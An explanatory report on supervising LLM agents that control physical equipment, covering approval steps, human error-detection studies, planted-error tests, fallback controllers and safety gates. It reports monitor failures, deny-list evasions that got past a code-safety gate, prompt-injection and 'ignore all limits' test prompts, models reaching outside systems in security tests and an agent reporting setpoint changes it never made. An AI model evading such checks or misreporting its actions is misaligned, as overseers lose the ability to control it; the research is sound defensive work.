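IoTGPT, a smart-home agent from January 2026, asks the user to review its whole plan once, before the plan runs. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent breaks a request such as "make the bedroom ready for sleep" into smaller tasks, like adjusting the air conditioner and dimming a lamp. It fills in settings from what it has learned about the user. If it has learned nothing relevant, it chooses a cautious value and marks it as uncertain. The user can change anything in the plan during the review, and the system remembers the changes.

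In a study with 15 participants, Yu and colleagues found that IoTGPT reduced mental effort and was easier to use than existing approaches. It lowers C in the rule because one review covers several actions. Its effect on d is less clear. Marking uncertain settings directs attention to them, but a high-confidence proposal to unlock a door would have no mark and could be easy to miss in a list of lamps. A better review screen would also mark actions that could do serious harm, whatever the system's confidence level.

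Households can also block the model's access to some devices entirely. Home Assistant, the software used in the simulated power cuts, has a built-in interface that limits an LLM to the devices the household has exposed to it. If the front-door lock isn't one of them, the household doesn't have to rely on the model to ask before unlocking the door. But Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, bypassed this interface because it excluded administrative tasks and they wanted to give their agents more autonomy. Other developers will have the same reason to bypass it. They might be less likely to bypass a finer limit, such as one that lets the model check the lock and lock the door but not unlock it.

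### How often designers add an approval step

Designers of office automation seldom require approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform where users connect an LLM to email, databases and other services by drawing a diagram.

| Route from the LLM to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
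| Through a person's approval | 167 | 2.8% |
| Through automatic checks or other logic | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Direct | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No such route found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Could not be traced | 372 | 6.2% |

About 4% of the workflows that can reach an outside action include approval. That figure is generous, because a workflow was counted as including approval if just one of its routes did, even if the others did not.

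These are public templates, many of them probably examples or tutorials, and most of the actions are things like sending a message or updating a table. Companies may add an approval step before they use them, and leaving it out can be sensible when little is at stake, by the rule above. The figures are a warning mainly for people who connect the same kind of workflow to a lock or a boiler, since they would have to add the approval step themselves.

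In one of the templates that Tang and colleagues examined, an LLM improves a piece of writing and a person approves or rejects it through Slack or email. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. Physical systems need a rule for unanswered requests too, and it should depend on the action. If nobody replies, a door should stay locked, while a water valve should close.

### People who never agreed to the system

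The person who answers the question is often not the person affected. Suppose the owner of a house is travelling and the heating agent asks whether it may turn off the heat in the spare room. The owner has forgotten that a friend is staying there and says yes. The question takes very little effort to answer, but it goes to someone who can't catch the error, so d is close to zero.

H should include harm to everyone in the building, and the system should ask someone in a position to know. Both are difficult in practice. A guest has no account and may not realise that a model controls the heating. The system could detect the guest with motion sensors or a camera, but that means monitoring another person who never agreed to it.

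Approval can also let one member of a household control another. If one partner holds the account, the system could lock the other out with all the required approvals. A confidence score or a confirmation message doesn't protect against this, because the account holder wants the lockout.

Controls that work without an account offer some protection. A guest should be able to turn up a radiator by hand, switch off a camera in their room and open the front door from the inside, and the model shouldn't be able to reverse any of these. Horvitz wanted users to be able to stop an automated service easily, and in a home that should apply to anyone in the room.

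### Should reversibility decide?

Some people would base a system's autonomy on whether its actions can be undone, rather than on how confident the model is. *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, argued that recoverability should determine how much autonomy companies give their agents. It followed incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached outside systems during security tests. In two of the three cases, people had set up the test environment incorrectly, and a model's confidence in its next action doesn't indicate whether someone has made that sort of mistake.

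Reversibility also has practical advantages. An engineer can assess it before the model runs, without relying on the model's own report, and it doesn't change when the provider installs a new version. Anyone can see that relocking a door won't bring back stolen property, whereas it is hard to show that a model makes fewer than one error in 8,000 with the lock.

Taken literally, though, the criterion gives some odd results. Giving the cat an extra portion of food is irreversible, yet few owners would want to be asked first. A wrong thermostat setting is easy to reverse, but only after someone notices. Somebody in an occupied house would probably correct it the same evening, but in an empty holiday home it could waste €5 a day for two weeks, or €70 in total.

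A better measure is the harm that remains after someone has noticed the mistake and done what they can to fix it:

H = harm per hour × hours until someone notices + cost of undoing the action + permanent damage

This keeps what is useful about reversibility and fits it into the original rule. It also gives reasonable defaults for a home, which a household could adjust:

| Action | Likely harm if wrong | Default |
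|---|---|---|
| Lower the heating by 1 °C in an occupied room | Slight discomfort | Act and display the change |
| Give the cat an extra portion | Slight, though permanent | Act |
| Turn off an oven | A spoiled meal | Act and send a message |
| Close the water valve after signs of a leak | An hour without water | Act and send a message |
| Turn on an oven | Possible fire | Ask someone who is at home |
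| Disarm the alarm or unlock the front door | Possible burglary | Ask every time |

In the first four rows, the system should still ask or do nothing if the model is very uncertain. In the last two, it should ask even if the model's reported confidence is 99.9%. With d at 0.8, a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly unlocking the door is still eight times the probability at which asking becomes worthwhile.

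## Can a supervising person catch the errors in time?

An approval step prevents harm only if the person approving can spot a mistake. The rule for choosing between acting and asking used illustrative figures, in which an attentive supervisor catches 80% of errors and an inattentive one 10%. Measured rates are often closer to 10%, and psychologists described most of the reasons long before AI agents existed.

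### The better the automation, the less practised the operator

Engineers who automate a plant usually leave the operator to check that the automatic control works and to take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. This skill and knowledge of the plant both fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for years may overcorrect like a beginner when taking over. Yet operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

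A supervisor who takes over control of a plant needs to know what it has been doing recently. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to act without that preparation.

"Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. The same could happen in buildings. A technician who has adjusted ventilation for 20 years can probably tell when an LLM's setting is odd, but a successor who has only approved the LLM's settings may not.

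Citing studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a shop's refrigerator slowly leaks refrigerant. The controller runs the compressor longer and the food stays at 4 °C, so the display looks normal until the compressor can't keep up. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes themselves and to fail obviously.

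### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose an LLM agent manages the refrigerators for a chain of shops, and a supervisor approves its requests. The supervisor could miss a mistake in several ways and let the food spoil.

An operator with automation bias has evidence that the machine is wrong but trusts the machine anyway. For example, an AI agent attributes a refrigerator's high temperature to an open door and recommends no action. The operator agrees, although the door sensor on the same screen shows that the door is shut.

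An operator who has lost situation awareness doesn't know what is going on. For example, an agent might have been compensating for a leak in a refrigerator all week. When it asks to pause the compressor for an hour, the operator doesn't know that the refrigerator is barely staying cold enough.

An operator with approval fatigue has stopped reading the requests. For example, a request plainly shows a new setpoint of 14 °C, but the operator approves it because the last 80 requests were fine.

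These problems need different remedies. A break may help the tired operator but won't reveal the leak. A longer history would help the operator who doesn't know about the leak, but it would give the tired operator more text to skip. Operators can also lose skills, so one who does notice the leak may no longer know how to keep the refrigerator cold by hand.

### What happens when the automation fails

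A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from several fields gives Bainbridge's argument some statistical support. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

The average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to take over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect because a taller tree has farther to fall.

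The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared a computer that only analysed information with one that also chose the action, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90. Only two of the six measured how well people took over, so the −0.90 is too uncertain to be a strong reason for leaving the choice of action to a person. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

Researchers dispute whether experienced operators show the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find this trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that the study was not a proper test of the effect. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe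 et al.), which also studied a complex control environment, found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The lumberjack effect is therefore a reason to test takeovers at a particular plant, but it isn't enough to predict the results.

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in studies of automated cars, where the car drives itself until the driver has to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of these studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or looking at something else, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They also took over sooner when the request included a sound or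 vibration than when it was purely visual.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a later review of 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% shorter takeover time and head-up displays with a 14.8% shorter one. If equipment operators respond similarly, a building owner should probably add a loud alarm before improving the dashboard.

However, average takeover times can be too reassuring. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some drivers could have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions come from these outliers. The 129-study analysis also measured how quickly people took over, not how well they then drove. A boiler operator, by contrast, may have several minutes to take over but has to work out what is wrong.

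Drivers at least know to take over when an alert sounds. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists silent failures, which come without a warning, among the factors that significantly affect takeover time. An agent that reports setpoint changes it never made, as in the Korean plant, also fails silently.

### How people supervise software agents

The most detailed recent measurements are of people supervising software agents, mainly for programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests.

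Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and approving the command did no damage. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

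An automatic classifier, a model that checks each command, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product that these results favour. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and a technician who would be held responsible if a building went cold might read more carefully. But an operator who approves routine requests all day could easily develop the same habit, and a drop from 17% to 5% is large.

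The errors in another experiment were harder to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect. Time spent was a better guide to success than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. A supervisor who clicks a lot may therefore not be checking anything.

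Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that a person supervising a heating agent needs to understand heating more than AI.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a hidden defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group is small, but it would be risky to assume that one failure will keep an operator alert.

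Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping basket that held only two. The researchers later built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

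Clearer displays may not help equipment operators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that making automation more transparent helped when the automation controlled individual components, but found no such benefit when it carried out procedures, which is closer to what an LLM agent does.

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to Anthropic usage data reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They also let more sessions run without approving anything. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). With experience, users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring the agent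 and interrupting it, but the figures don't show how many errors their interruptions caught.

None of these software results gives a detection rate for heating systems or locks, where the rate could be higher or lower. An equipment operator may have independent thermometers and more time, which should help. But a programmer can rerun code in seconds, while a bad setpoint may take hours to noticeably change the room's temperature.

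### An attention budget

Even a perfect supervisor has limited time. Suppose 200 devices each send one request an hour, and a proper review takes 30 seconds. Reviewing everything takes

200 × 30 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes of work per hour

An operator who spends half of each hour on reviews can check 60 requests in that time, or 30% of the total. Reviewing every request would take four such operators.

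The operator could also try to review all 200 requests in the 30 minutes, at nine seconds each. The table compares three ways to use the time. It assumes that a 30-second review catches 80% of errors and that a nine-second review catches 14%, which is about the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

| How the operator spends 30 minutes | Requests reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds each on a random selection | 60 | 30% × 80% = 24% |
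| 9 seconds each on every request | 200 | 14% |
| 30 seconds each on the riskiest requests, if these contain 90% of the errors | 60 | 90% × 80% = 72% |

The arrangement in the second row is the worst of the three at catching errors, although it would look best in an audit because a person has approved every action. The third depends on how well something other than the supervisor ranks the requests, and an agent that fails to detect its own mistake will rank that request near the bottom.

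Requests don't arrive evenly, either. After a power cut, all 200 devices might need a decision at once. The last device would wait 100 minutes, even if the operator did nothing else. A plan based on the average number of requests per hour would fail during such a surge, when supervision is especially important.

Cutting the number of requests often helps more than speeding up the reviews. If 170 of the 200 requests are for changes of less than 1 °C that the owner will allow automatically, reviewing the other 30 takes 15 minutes.

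### Does supervising an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that more time would not solve everything, because "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's work, people need attention, knowledge of the task and a habit of questioning what they see. Delegating the task gives them fewer chances to practise these, so they become worse supervisors as the agent does more.

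Supervisors' approvals could create a feedback loop if developers use them to train or evaluate the next model. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training can reward those qualities instead of correct actions. The next model's mistakes would then be harder to catch. A building that rents its model from a company would be affected even if its own operators were careful.

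Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers and employers:

- **Deliberate friction.** The operator records a decision before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Better displays.** The software groups related actions, checks routine properties itself and directs attention to the decisions that need judgment.
- **Rotation and breaks.** People move between tasks, and several people share long or high-stakes shifts.
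- **Practice.** Operators regularly do the work without AI.

Friction could reduce automation bias because the operator forms a view before the agent can influence it. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Friction also takes time. If writing down an expected setpoint takes 20 seconds, the operator in the attention budget example can review 36 requests an hour instead of 60, so this step makes sense mainly for serious decisions.

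Bainbridge suggested something close to the last remedy in 1983. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Practice reduces efficiency somewhat, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

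The evidence is stronger for some parts of the argument than for others. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session of approving commands, but a decline over a few hours shows fatigue rather than a lasting loss of skill. For long-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, self-reports, and studies of activities such as essay writing. Nobody seems to have followed the same people for years as they supervised LLM agents on equipment. It is still reasonable to expect skill loss, because the basic mechanism doesn't depend on the type of machine.

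Mitchell and colleagues dispute some people's expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise and keep track of. They partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but no display can fix an exhausting schedule or a lack of expertise.

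### Supervising from above, or only when it matters

An opinion piece on Mondaq, a site for legal and business commentary, argues that the most advanced agents are already too fast and opaque for a person to follow. It proposes that machines monitor each step and that people supervise at a higher level, using the machines' warnings.

The piece offers no data, but Anthropic's experiment supports part of its argument. The classifier caught over six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Automatic checks can also interrupt people less. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use its automatic review.

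According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision. A similar check on a refrigerator agent would also need sensor readings, which should come directly from the sensors instead of the agent's summary.

But in another test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its user's authorisation. Anthropic doesn't consider the classifier a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. A person who waits for a machine's warnings also has, once again, the role Bainbridge described, watching a system that rarely needs intervention.

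Another proposal is to ask for human decisions only on rare and important matters. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests, perhaps because plans are easier to judge or matter more to them. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just want something else.

Reducing the number of requests probably helps, since detection fell during Anthropic's sessions. But it isn't enough, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Someone who decides only once a month also gets little practice, so a plant that reserves people for emergencies has to train them for that role.

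People can also use their judgment before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set controls in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the result. For the refrigerators, an hour spent deciding which temperatures are acceptable for each kind of food is probably more useful than an hour spent approving 120 separate changes.

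The evidence favours automated checks for routine requests and human review for plans and serious decisions. But almost all of it comes from software rather than physical devices, so owners should test the arrangement on their own equipment before relying on it.

### Testing supervision with planted errors

The usual signs of supervision, such as a high approval rate, are easy to record but are weak evidence that the supervision works. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call it an error to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Asking operators how confident they are doesn't help much either, as the programming experiment showed.

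Planting known errors tests the operator more directly. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and cite research on airport security, where software inserts images of threats into baggage X-rays. For the refrigerators, the owner could add a false request to raise a setpoint to 14 °C. The software would block the change even if the operator approved it, and reveal the test afterwards.

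Some of the planted errors should be subtle, such as a believable setpoint for the wrong refrigerator, because operators may catch an absurd temperature but miss less obvious errors. The owner should also count how often operators refuse correct requests, because otherwise an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score.

A few tests aren't enough to establish a high detection rate. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. An operator with a true detection rate of 90% would catch 30 in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a perfect score on 30 is good evidence of a rate above 90%. Running 30 tests takes about seven months at one planted error a week.

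Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Telling operators about the tests in advance and revealing each one promptly should reduce this loss of trust, but might not prevent it. Planted errors may also make people more watchful than usual, as visible failures did in the programming experiment. The measured rate would then overstate how often operators would catch errors in a plant where real errors are rare.

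Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers may misuse the results as a performance score. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining. Blaming the supervisor would be especially unfair if the schedule allowed only nine seconds per request.

An operator who spots an error must still take control in time, so the owner should test takeovers as well. On a quiet day, the owner could switch the agent off without warning and time how long the operator takes to notice, work out the state of the equipment and bring it under stable manual control. If food starts to spoil after 40 minutes and the operator needs an hour, the operator will be too late even if they spot every error.

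## Which limits can be built in so that nobody has to watch for them?

If an operator can't take over a refrigerator in time, a separate thermostat that restarts the compressor at 6 °C can still save the food. A fixed limit like this works even if nobody has noticed the problem, but it only covers problems that somebody anticipated.

Suppose an LLM agent runs the pump and heater of a hot-water tank in a dairy. The tank could overflow, and the heater could burn out if it switches on when the tank is empty. Engineers could add these limits:

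| Limit | What goes in | What it decides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted commands | The name of the command | Whether the agent may use it at all | A permitted command at the wrong moment |
| Value and rate limits | The requested value and recent ones | Whether the value is too high or changes too fast | A wrong value inside the range |
| Hardware interlock | The state of another part, such as a low-water switch | Whether the heater can get power | Hazards that nobody wired in |
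| Independent sensor | A second measurement of the level | Whether the tank is really as full as the first sensor shows | A fault that affects both sensors |
| Timeout | The time since the last valid message | Whether the agent is still responding | An agent that responds promptly with bad commands |
| Fallback controller | Sensor readings | What the pump and heater do without the agent | Situations its simple rules don't cover |
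| Emergency stop | A button press or an alarm signal | Whether the equipment keeps running | Harm caused by stopping |

### From command lists to fallback controllers

An allow-list limits the agent to the actions listed, while a deny-list blocks only the actions listed. The allow-list is safer because it blocks anything its author didn't think of. It can also block sensible requests, including some of the 25 commands that the safety layer at the Korean plant rejected.

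*APEXA* (2026) describes value and rate limits for the motors of a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Before a motor moves, fixed code checks the limit switches, permitted positions, speed and duration, and guards against any single move of more than half the motor's travel. The researchers tested four models on 50 adversarial scenarios each, including one that told the model to ignore all limits and move to position 999. They report no motor-safety failures in the 200 trials. Fixed code gives the same answer to the same command, so the result mainly shows that the programmers implemented the five checks correctly, and is weak evidence about hazards that the checks don't cover.

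An interlock prevents two conditions from occurring together. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a lift that can't move while its doors are open. Ideally, the same interlocks apply to people and to the AI agent. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes a coating machine where an interlock that stops an action from the operator's panel also stops it from the agent. But several rules, such as limits on how fast the power may rise and how thick the coating may get, exist only as project policy, so the machine won't enforce them. The researchers have not tested the safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it.

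An independent sensor should have its own route to the equipment. A float switch near the top of the tank can cut the pump's power directly, so it stops the pump even if the agent's software has the wrong reading for the water level. Limescale could still jam both the float and the main sensor.

Timeouts are easy to get wrong. In the design that Du and Chan describe, the controller keeps the previous setting when a call to the LLM times out. That is harmless if the setting is a room temperature of 21 °C, but a pump that was filling a tank will go on filling it. The controller should therefore switch the pump off when a call times out.

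When a limit blocks the agent, something else has to run the equipment. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the LLM has no authority to execute anything. A validator checks each proposal, and a fallback that engineers designed in advance takes over if the proposal fails. *From Detection to Action* (2026) checks recovery plans against the interlocks, the operating range and the physical behaviour of the plant, and also uses a fallback if no plan passes.

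### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture is the best-known way to arrange a fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list without adding, deleting or changing any item, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

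Often nobody can tell whether a command to a machine is the best one, so Simplex checks only whether the safe controller could still recover if the command went ahead. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle.

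The monitor has to switch before the limit is reached, because equipment takes time to respond. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. In the dairy, suppose the inlet valve takes two minutes to close and the level is rising by 5 cm a minute. If water keeps flowing at the full rate until the valve shuts, the monitor has to switch when the water is 10 cm below the limit.

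A built-in limit has also saved a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw it happening from another aircraft and called over the radio three times, but had no way to take control. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

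Simplex suits LLMs because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a dairy could change its LLM without repeating the whole safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for supervising learned components while they run, since researchers can't yet verify realistic ones completely. Sha requires that the complex software be unable to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller respond in time and work despite the faults the engineers planned for. The safety argument no longer holds if the LLM can edit the simple controller's settings.

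### Slowing down before the brim

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, which can wear out equipment if it happens repeatedly. A control barrier function instead adjusts the agent's command only as much as needed to keep the system within safe limits.

Let x be the state of the equipment and u the command. The state changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u, where f(x) is what happens anyway and B(x)u is the effect of the command. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. In the version used in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command u satisfies

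∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The maximum speed at which the equipment may approach the limit falls as it gets closer and reaches zero at the limit, where h = 0. A filter checks each command from the agent and replaces any that would break the condition with the nearest command that satisfies it.

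The tank needs only one variable, the water level x in metres. *The Separator, a Two-Phase Oil and Water Gravity CPS Separator Testbed* (2020) treats a tank as unsafe above 80% of its capacity. If the dairy's tank is 2.5 m tall, the same margin puts the limit at 2 m, so h = 2 − x. Let u be the rate at which the pump raises the level, and ignore any water that people draw off, since that only lowers it. Then h falls at the rate u, and the condition becomes

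−u ≥ −α(2 − x), or u ≤ α(2 − x)

With α set to 0.1 per minute, an agent that always asks for a rise of 5 cm a minute gets the following:

| Water level | Gap to the limit | Fastest permitted rise | What the pump does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100 cm | 10 cm per minute | 5 cm per minute |
| 1.5 m | 50 cm | 5 cm per minute | 5 cm per minute |
| 1.8 m | 20 cm | 2 cm per minute | 2 cm per minute |
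| 1.95 m | 5 cm | 0.5 cm per minute | 0.5 cm per minute |
| 2.0 m | 0 cm | 0 | Stops |

Real controllers act in steps, and *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a version of the condition for them, h(next) ≥ γ h(now), with γ between 0 and 1. After k steps, h is at least γᵏ times its starting value, which can't be negative if the tank started safe. With one step a minute and γ = 0.9, the water may close up to a tenth of the remaining gap each minute, as in the table.

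The proof assumes that the filter keeps running. If the filter sets the pump to raise the level by 2 cm a minute when the level is 1.8 m and then crashes, the level will reach the 2 m limit in ten minutes, so the tank also needs a timeout that stops the pump well before then.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies how such filters fail when the safety rule conflicts with what the actuators can do. Suppose a return pipe that the agent can't close adds 3 cm a minute. Once the gap is below 30 cm, the condition is broken even with the pump off. An engineer has to find this problem before the tank is in use and fix it with a drain valve or a lower limit.

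### A gate for code that an agent writes

A tank has few commands, so an engineer can list them all. An agent that writes its own control programs could produce almost anything. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, faced this problem in a laboratory at Duke University that holds single charged atoms in place with electric fields and controls them with lasers. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the experiments itself, but every call it makes has to pass a gate:

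1. Software scans the script for forbidden constructs, such as commands that reach the host computer's operating system.
2. It runs the script in a simulation on a separate machine and records every operation the hardware would perform.
3. It compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operators have set for that device.
4. If everything is within limits, it issues a token that works once, for that exact call. It blocks any call that breaks a limit.
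5. If the script uses a device without limits, or the simulation can't reach a verdict, the call waits for a person.

A person must also approve actions that could do irreversible damage. The operators gave the agent no control over some hardware. The gate blocks any script that uses the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

Working from short prompts, the agent built routines for five stages of calibration and needed advice in only one stage. The researchers then attacked the gate on a second system, at the University of Maryland, to find its weaknesses. They used 1,932 scripts and about 250 other tests. The gate approved all 631 of the scripts that were realistic calibration work, so its limits weren't too tight for ordinary use. It also rejected every intended action that exceeded a configured limit.

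Some deliberate evasions got through. The scan in step 1 uses a deny-list, and a programmer can nearly always write a forbidden operation in a form that isn't on the list. The simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and another tool could run a submitted file without review. The researchers plan to replace the deny-list with an allow-list.

The simulation also follows only one path through each script. Its light detector always returns zero, so it never reaches a step that would raise a voltage after detecting light. The scan rejects obvious cases of this, but the gate's guarantee covers only scripts whose operations don't depend on a measurement. It wouldn't cover a heating program that responds to a thermometer, so this design can't be copied to a building without changes.

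### Limits in the device's own description

Writing limits separately for every installation is a lot of work. In *Device Context Protocol*, Yang (2026) proposes including them in the device's description. A lamp's description, for example, states that brightness is a percentage from 0 to 100 and that changing it requires a permission called "lamp.write". Some commands also allow a dry run, which predicts the result without changing anything. Software called the Bridge, which runs on a computer between the LLM and the device, checks each call against the description. The software on the device is small enough for a cheap microcontroller.

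Yang gave five models 60 adversarial prompts about a lamp, three times each, and collected 675 calls. The permissions worked best. The models tried to reboot the lamp 138 times without permission, and the Bridge blocked every attempt, while the ordinary Model Context Protocol let them all through.

The Bridge refused 125 of the 160 calls that followed prompt injections, or 78%. It refused all seven calls in which the model obeyed the injected text and tried to reboot the lamp. In the other 153, the model put the text into the lamp's label, and the Bridge refused 118 of those because the text was too long or contained characters that weren't allowed. Yang added these limits on text after the experiment showed that an early version had none, so the 78% partly reflects a repair made for this kind of attack. A well-written description in OpenAPI, a common format for web services, did equally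 well, so the protection comes from writing down the limits, whatever the format.

The Bridge refused 11% of the calls that followed requests for out-of-range values and 6% of those that followed requests meant to cause confusion over units. These rates are low because the models had usually corrected the number themselves, for example by sending 100 when the prompt asked for 200. But a range limit can't catch every mix-up. If someone wants 72 °F and the model sends 72 to a device that works in Celsius, a room thermostat with a sensible range will refuse it, but a water heater might accept it and produce scalding water.

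The permissions don't limit how often the agent may use a command. By default, the device also accepts any message that reaches it, so anything that can bypass the Bridge can bypass the limits too.

### Restarting code that a model wrote

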